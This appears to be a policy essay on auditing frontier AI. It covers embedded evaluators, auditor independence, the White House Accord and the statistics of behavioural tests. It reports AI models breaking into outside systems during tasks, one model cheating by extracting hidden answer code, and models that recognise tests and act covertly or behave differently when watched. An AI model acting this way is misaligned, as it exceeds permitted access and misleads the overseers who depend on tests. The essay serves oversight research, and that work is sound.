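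Governments could arrange something similar for Kestrel. They would first agree on a test for unauthorised intrusion and how many times to run it. Each government would accredit its own auditors and let experts from the other countries inspect their work. Once an auditor in the developer's home country had tested Kestrel, foreign regulators would accept the report and add only local tests, such as whether Kestrel behaves equally well when users write in Portuguese. If five countries each required a separate $1 million audit, the developer would pay $5 million and expose its secrets to five teams. With mutual recognition, it might pay little more than $1 million and share its secrets with one team.

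Accepting other countries' audits would be harder for AI models than for kettles. The kettle in a shop is nearly identical to the one tested in the laboratory, but a developer can change an AI model the day after its test. A lenient auditor in one country could also let a dangerous model into every other member's market, so members would need the right to stop accepting that country's reports. And a government might refuse to let foreign experts review an audit that involved military secrets.

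Mutual recognition would help little if most developers in an important country had no independent audits to recognise. Brundage and colleagues name China as the clearest example of a country that produces many frontier systems but lags in outside assessment. They want several governments to support the body that supervises auditors, and each to have the power to appoint and remove board members. That body would itself be a small international institution, although it would supervise auditors and have no power to inspect states.

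### Embedded evaluators

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated OpenAI after its agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or missed important details. Such short visits give outsiders little chance to learn how a company works.

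On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which developers would let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could follow a model through training, talk to the engineers and investigate surprising behaviour as it appeared. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the day the essay came out. The White House Accord, signed later that month, also commits companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

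Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. These ties raised an obvious question about independence. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

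Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more convincing. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the private information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them.

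Other evaluators may have much less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier will study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical risks of AI, is in this tier. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

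On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, and will test the company's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

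The terms are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's account of the terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than reporting nothing, but readers might not learn what the engineer said.

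Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

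Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. This is a sensible place to start, since the largest run may carry the greatest risk, but another model could misbehave even if METR finds no problems there.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

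Employees also need to know that they can talk to evaluators safely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, other employees may hesitate to speak to an evaluator unless the law protects them.

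Under these voluntary arrangements, the company chooses the evaluators and can decline to renew their access. A law could give accredited auditors a right of entry, let an authority choose among them, and require the company to respond to what they find.

### Auditors who go easy on their clients

The main objection to private auditors is that they have a reason to please the companies that hire them. An auditor who reports serious faults in Kestrel might lose its developer's business, and other developers might avoid her too. Evaluators already face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

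In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors needed official approval, but each plant chose and paid its own.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

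- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the difference.

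The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change both their reports and the behaviour of the companies they audit. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

### What the United States changed after Enron

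The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other services. At the time, accounting firms reviewed one another's work. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, the rival firm Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen.

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this system of peer review for the auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB sets audit standards, inspects accounting firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Listed companies and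 securities brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on winning clients.

The Act also banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and gave the job of choosing the auditor to independent directors instead of managers, though the company still pays the auditor. The PCAOB found in 2023 that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected, and in 39 per cent the following year. It often selects riskier audits, so these figures probably overstate the problem across the market, but they are high for a system that has been supervised for two decades.

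For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. Its inspectors reviewed eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. China accepted foreign inspection of some sensitive records when its companies had a lot to lose, but it might resist much more strongly if the records concerned a frontier model with military uses.

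### Which remedies would work for AI

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. This is a useful remedy, but the body would need to hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

A central fund would be easier to adapt. If ten developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, together they could pay $50 million a year into the fund, and a public authority could pay the auditors from it. This works even with very few developers, because no auditor's fee depends on a particular client's approval. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January that the field make progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. In November, companies and evaluators were still negotiating separate arrangements.

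Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them. A developer that disliked a report could offer less next time. Auditors paid from a central fund would therefore also need a legal right of access.

Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many approved auditors. Only a handful of groups may be able to test Kestrel for biological risks. If there are just three, each will soon know every developer's secrets, and developers will quickly learn which one is most lenient. An authority could still choose the auditor itself, taking account of expertise and conflicts of interest. The choice would not be random, but the developer would no longer make it.

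Repeat checks could be easier for AI audits than for the pollution audits in Gujarat. An engineer cannot measure last week's smoke again, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the AI system that the auditor tested. A national institute could rerun a random tenth of the tests and compare the results. This would expose invented or careless results, but not poorly designed tests.

Bonuses for accuracy would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy in AI audits. Engineers in Gujarat could compare an auditor's reading with another measurement of the same chimney. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether Kestrel will misbehave next year, so a bonus could reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

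Limits on the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client would also need adjustment. In other fields, the usual threshold is 10 or 15 per cent. An auditor with only frontier developers as clients would need at least seven of them, paying similar amounts, to keep each below 15 per cent. This is unrealistic for most auditors, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI might need a higher threshold. An auditor could also take other clients, or receive its fees from the central fund.

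A ban on auditors consulting for the companies they audit would be simpler, and would probably prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic while their joint business continued. Rules about shares are more difficult because many experts used to work for developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclosed their holdings.

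Small auditors might still avoid the most dangerous models for fear that a lawsuit would cost more than their entire income. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice and act in good faith, but careless auditors would remain liable. They also suggest training academic researchers to increase the supply of auditors. Until there are more auditors, requiring thorough audits of every frontier model would encourage hurried work, so a government might do better to begin with the few most capable developers.

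## The case against an international mandate

The United States government opposes binding international audits and prefers to let developers regulate themselves. Others share parts of this position. The computer scientist Yann LeCun regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, thinks the AI Act is enough. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has praised the American approach as a significant step.

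Opponents of an international mandate disagree with each other about regulation. Virkkunen is defending a binding law with large fines, while, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the Commission in which Virkkunen serves, signed Stubb and Støre's Call. Dario Amodei signed the White House Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

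Some evidence supports LeCun. Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during testing because a configuration error had given them internet access, and a correctly configured test would have contained them. But the error explains how the models got out, not why they entered other people's computers once they could. Many aviation accidents are engineering failures too, and governments inspect aircraft partly for that reason.

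### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had decided that federal agencies should use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Each signatory committed its company to four layers of control:

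1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
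3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The Accord applies to incidents like the one at Hugging Face because its first layer covers training. The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses the company's controls rather than assessing its models directly. If Kestrel tried to break into other machines every week and the developer's software caught it every time, the auditor could truthfully report that the controls worked. A good auditor would still want to test Kestrel, since she could not otherwise know what the software had missed, but the Accord does not require her to.

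The Accord also omits most of what would make audits comparable between companies. National Law Review lists omissions including the auditor's qualifications, the meaning of independence, the test methods and whether anyone must publish the results. The text does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the text supports her warning.

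Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, might already have some power over them, since it can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned, for example, would be taking a legal risk.

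Implementation began slowly. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the six companies and agreed on the dates set out in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

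The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started work in early January might have no agreed criteria to audit against.

The White House named no auditors when it announced the dates, and no company appears to have published an audit report under the Accord by then. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, but under separate arrangements they negotiated themselves. Anthropic can decide whether METR's staff at the company count as the external auditor, because the Accord contains no definition that would exclude them.

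### Executive Order 14409

The administration's other instrument is older and covers only cyber capabilities. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to examine a frontier model before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event. The administration cut the period to 30 days after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and AI adviser to Trump, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump signed the revised order on 2 June.

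The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Kestrel 2 might go through the process like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
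2. The developer asks the government whether Kestrel 2 is over the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline at any stage. The order also forbids using these provisions to create a licence or permit for new models. If officials found on day 29 that Kestrel 2 could shut down a hospital network, they could not use the order to stop its release. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law. In practice, refusing might harm the developer, and TechTarget (2026) notes that companies with government contracts may feel obliged to take part in a process that is "voluntary on paper".

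Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rulebook private and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. There is a good reason to classify the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, but it is harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Outsiders currently have few ways to learn which models the government has examined or what it found.

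### Immature tests

A law that requires an audit has to specify what the auditor measures. If nobody agrees on how to measure it, legislators can either write a poor test into the law or leave the important words undefined. A treaty makes both mistakes harder to correct, because many governments have to agree to any amendment. Opponents conclude that governments should wait.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a proposed American framework, supports the early steps of this argument. It finds no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors), or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The framework's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition. The institute also notes that four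 years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. A hundred countries could need much longer to agree on such a definition.

But a law can require an audit without describing the test. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, and a standing board like the one Manheim and colleagues propose could keep the methods current. While governments wait, developers have less reason to pay for better tests because nobody requires any. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards on AI agents to mature, according to Biometric Update.

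This answer works better for some duties than for others. Governments could already require a developer to admit auditors, keep logs and report intrusions, none of which needs a perfect test. But a developer facing a ban on releasing any model that scores above a certain figure is entitled to know the test in advance, and nobody can yet say what the test for loss of control would be.

### Costs that favour large companies

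Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a price of $1 million for a moderate level of assurance, which is 5 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million and 0.0025 per cent for a company that earns $40 billion. The start-up might stop building its own models and rent one from the larger company instead, which gives the larger company a reason to support the rule. International rules would put the start-up at a greater disadvantage if each country added its own audit.

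Governments can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. A developer above California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue on a $1 million audit. But a revenue threshold would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, would instead add duties only where a model has serious cyber capability and exposure to harm is foreseeable. A start-up with a harmless model would pay nothing under his scheme, whatever its revenue.

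Self-policing can also protect large companies. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A start-up can at least read a public law and lobby against it, but it has no part in the six competitors' meetings.

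### Rules that only the honest obey

Trump said in May that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The underlying argument is that a binding rule puts those who comply at a disadvantage. Audits slow down the developers that submit to them, and some countries will refuse to join, or will join and cheat, so their developers will catch up. If the lead in AI brings military power, the governments least willing to keep their promises will gain that power as a result of the rule.

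Some countries evade international rules. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Yet If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. A rule can therefore be worth having even if some countries evade it.

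How useful this comparison is depends on the danger. If the danger is models that hack into hospitals, auditing four-fifths of them would prevent a lot of harm. But the same draft treaty is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its drafters consider a single such system outside the treaty as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a treaty that stopped nine out of ten developers would still fail. The drafters conclude that members must treat any outsider's project as a threat of that size, but an opponent could conclude that no treaty will be good enough.

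How much an audit delays developers also matters. The Trump administration was willing to invite developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days. If auditors worked alongside the developer's own testers during that time, the delay could be close to zero. But Trump's objection would be strong against a rule that paused training for six months.

Evasion is a bigger problem for national laws and voluntary codes than for an international mandate. Foreign rivals are exempt from a national law, so they have no need to cheat. A careless company can leave a voluntary code at any time, while careful companies bear the cost of complying. The risk of evasion is therefore a reason to bring more countries under the rule, provided that their compliance can be checked.

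### Who would control a world body

Suppose an international agency could forbid the release of Kestrel 2. Its officials would decide who may use one of the most powerful systems in the world, so governments and companies would try hard to influence them. Most of the experts they relied on would have worked for developers, and voters could not remove the officials. Under national laws, a developer that loses its case can take its model to another country, but the agency's decision would apply everywhere.

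In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. An international agency could make a similar mistake for every country at once.

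Supporters of an agency can reply that a single government did this without a treaty. A few companies and one government already hold most of the power that opponents fear. Under Executive Order 14409, the administration helps choose which companies get early access to the strongest models. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* describes this as a way to favour some companies over others. Countries without large developers have no say in these choices, although they use the models in public services.

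Governments could also divide the work between agencies. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on 26 September and pointed to two existing agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. A company that captured one would still face the other. Companies would also have less reason to capture an agency that could publish findings but not block a release. Opponents can fairly answer that the IAEA also began with modest powers and later acquired intrusive ones.

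### Enough regulators already

Virkkunen's view is part of a broader argument that existing bodies already cover these issues and that another agency would add meetings and contradictory rules. Computer intrusion is a crime in most countries. Executive Order 14409 directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to commit it, and the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The FTC has opened an investigation and is expected to demand documents and testimony. The ITU group that writes security standards went from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year.

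These laws mostly apply after the damage is done, and some fit AI badly. The main American computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission. It covers a criminal who tells Kestrel to break into a bank, but if Kestrel breaks in unasked while doing another job, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it. The ITU's standards are voluntary unless a government or a contract requires them.

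The AI Act is the best example for Virkkunen's side, because the Commission can enforce it even against an American company that offers its model in Europe. But the Commission acts for the EU, which leaves countries such as Australia without comparable powers.

The argument from duplication could leave the United States with less regulation than it has now. The White House has proposed a policy framework that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the binding duties on American developers and leave only voluntary commitments in their place.

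### A fair test of the voluntary route

The deadlines of 31 December and 31 January provide an early check, because anyone will be able to count how many of the six companies have named an auditor and see whether each auditor has other business with the company it audits. Meeting the dates would be a modest success, given that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no published safety framework during 2025. The voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 did not prevent this year's incidents.

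Self-policing will face a harder test when an auditor finds something serious. Suppose she reports that the developer's monitoring misses a third of Kestrel 2's attempts to break into other machines. If the developer postpones the release, repairs the monitoring, and lets her test it again and publish the result, it will have done what a good law would require. Several cases like that, at different companies and with money at stake, would be strong evidence for self-policing. If the developer releases Kestrel 2 on schedule and hires a different auditor the next year, the Accord will have failed in the situation it was written for. A year of only favourable reports would be hard to interpret, and would be very weak evidence if their scope stayed secret.

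The number of incidents matters most, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the six companies together had been causing an average of three serious intrusions every six months. Even if nothing improved, there would be about a one in twenty chance of six months passing without one (e⁻³ is about 0.05). Six months without an intrusion would therefore be encouraging, and a year without one much more so. This holds only if the companies report every intrusion, because a company that hides its incidents has the same public record as one that has none. Advocates of self-policing so have a reason to support at least one binding duty, which is to report intrusions.

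If the voluntary approach fails, governments could try national laws before a treaty. Congress could make the four layers compulsory, and it is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. A US law would deal with careless American developers, but not with models from countries that had no such law.

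## Can behavioural audits find what they look for?

If a government bans Kestrel because it failed an audit, the developer will go to court and argue that the test was unfair. If Kestrel passes and later shuts down a hospital, the victims' lawyers will argue that the test was too weak. In both cases the court has to decide what the audit result proves.

Showing that a model can break into a computer is much easier than showing that it will not. The behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, the result may depend on how the auditor set up the test, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Realistic tests are also dangerous, and several models attacked outsiders during such tests in 2026.

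### Rare behaviour

Suppose Kestrel breaks into another machine in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it stays within bounds in one run is 1 − p, so the chance that it does so in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest p that is still plausible after n clean runs. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

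Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

This gives the limit of 1 per cent for 300 clean runs, and the table lists the limits for other numbers of runs.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Break-ins per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
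| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so a model with 300 clean runs may never break in. But a regulator who wants to be confident of fewer than 100 break-ins per million uses needs more than 30,000 clean runs. A single break-in in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor repeats a single task 300 times, she learns a lot about that task but little about others. Some repetition is still necessary. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. One model had mixed results on 39 of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 45. An auditor who tried each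 puzzle once could easily have underestimated either model. Going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty, so after the first few repeats she would probably learn more from new puzzles.

The auditor can also make break-ins more likely by tempting Kestrel with forbidden files. If Kestrel stays within bounds 300 times, its break-in rate in ordinary work is probably well below 1 per cent. She cannot say how far below, because nobody knows how to convert a rate under temptation into a rate in ordinary use.

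### One model, several scores

An auditor tests a model through a harness, the software that gives it tasks, stores its notes and lets it use tools. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, reports results from September 2026 on a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in a standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

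The second harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in that harness with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

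Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Several reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent from the other harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the standard one.

If a law imposed extra duties on models that scored 80 per cent or more, Astra would be above the threshold in one harness and below it in the other, and its developer would prefer the lower score. When testing for dangerous abilities, the auditor should use the strongest set-up she can build, because a capable criminal would do the same. But to rank models from different companies, she needs to use one harness for all of them.

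Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

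| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Evaluators can reasonably count cheating as either a failure or a success. Counting every cheat as a failure could underestimate a model that might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although in a test of hacking ability, stealing the answer may be the skill that worries people.

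METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI and from other test scores, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a court would find it hard to review, and those other scores came from OpenAI, the company being assessed.

### What happened when governments tested together

An international standard would require institutes in different countries to get comparable results. The International Network has held three joint exercises to learn how to do this. In the second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, members checked whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

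Seah and colleagues describe the third exercise, in which all ten members of the Network except the United States took part. In the first half, the testers gave models tools and checked, in English and eight other languages, whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The larger of two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 per cent in its worst language to 57 per cent in its best. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent.

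In the earlier, conversational exercise, the best pass rates were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so Seah and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive. It suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools.

The low pass rates also partly reflect incompetence. In some harmless tasks, a model failed if it could not operate its tools, even if it did nothing dangerous. Translation mistakes also broke some of the tools. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, so they could not tell how much of the difference between languages was due to chance.

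Marking was another problem, because the two further models that acted as judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed this as harmless.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so large audits will depend on such judges. Suppose a judge misses a fifth of Kestrel's break-ins. After 300 runs that the judge marks as clean, the upper limit on Kestrel's true break-in rate is about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That loss is modest if the auditor knows the judge's error rate, which she can learn only by having people mark a sample.

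In the other half of the exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzles affected the scores most. One model solved about 68 per cent of an easier set and 11 per cent of a harder one. Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores, since signs of them appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A wrong file name in one puzzle caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

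Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which of the two models did worse when they made the models' output more random. Such a slip does little harm in a research exercise meant to improve methods, but it could cost a developer millions if a fine depended on the result.

The Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. The guidance covers the choice of tests, comparable settings and scoring, and ways to bring out a model's full ability, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If governments wrote this guidance into law, two institutes with different results would at least have to explain the difference.

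### When a model recognises the test

In 2014 researchers drove Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads and measured far more pollution than the cars produced in the laboratory. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions during the test. AI models can also recognise tests, even without being programmed to do so.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from its user. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026),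 a follow-up by researchers at the same two organisations, confirmed that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. An OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of it in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognising tests made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

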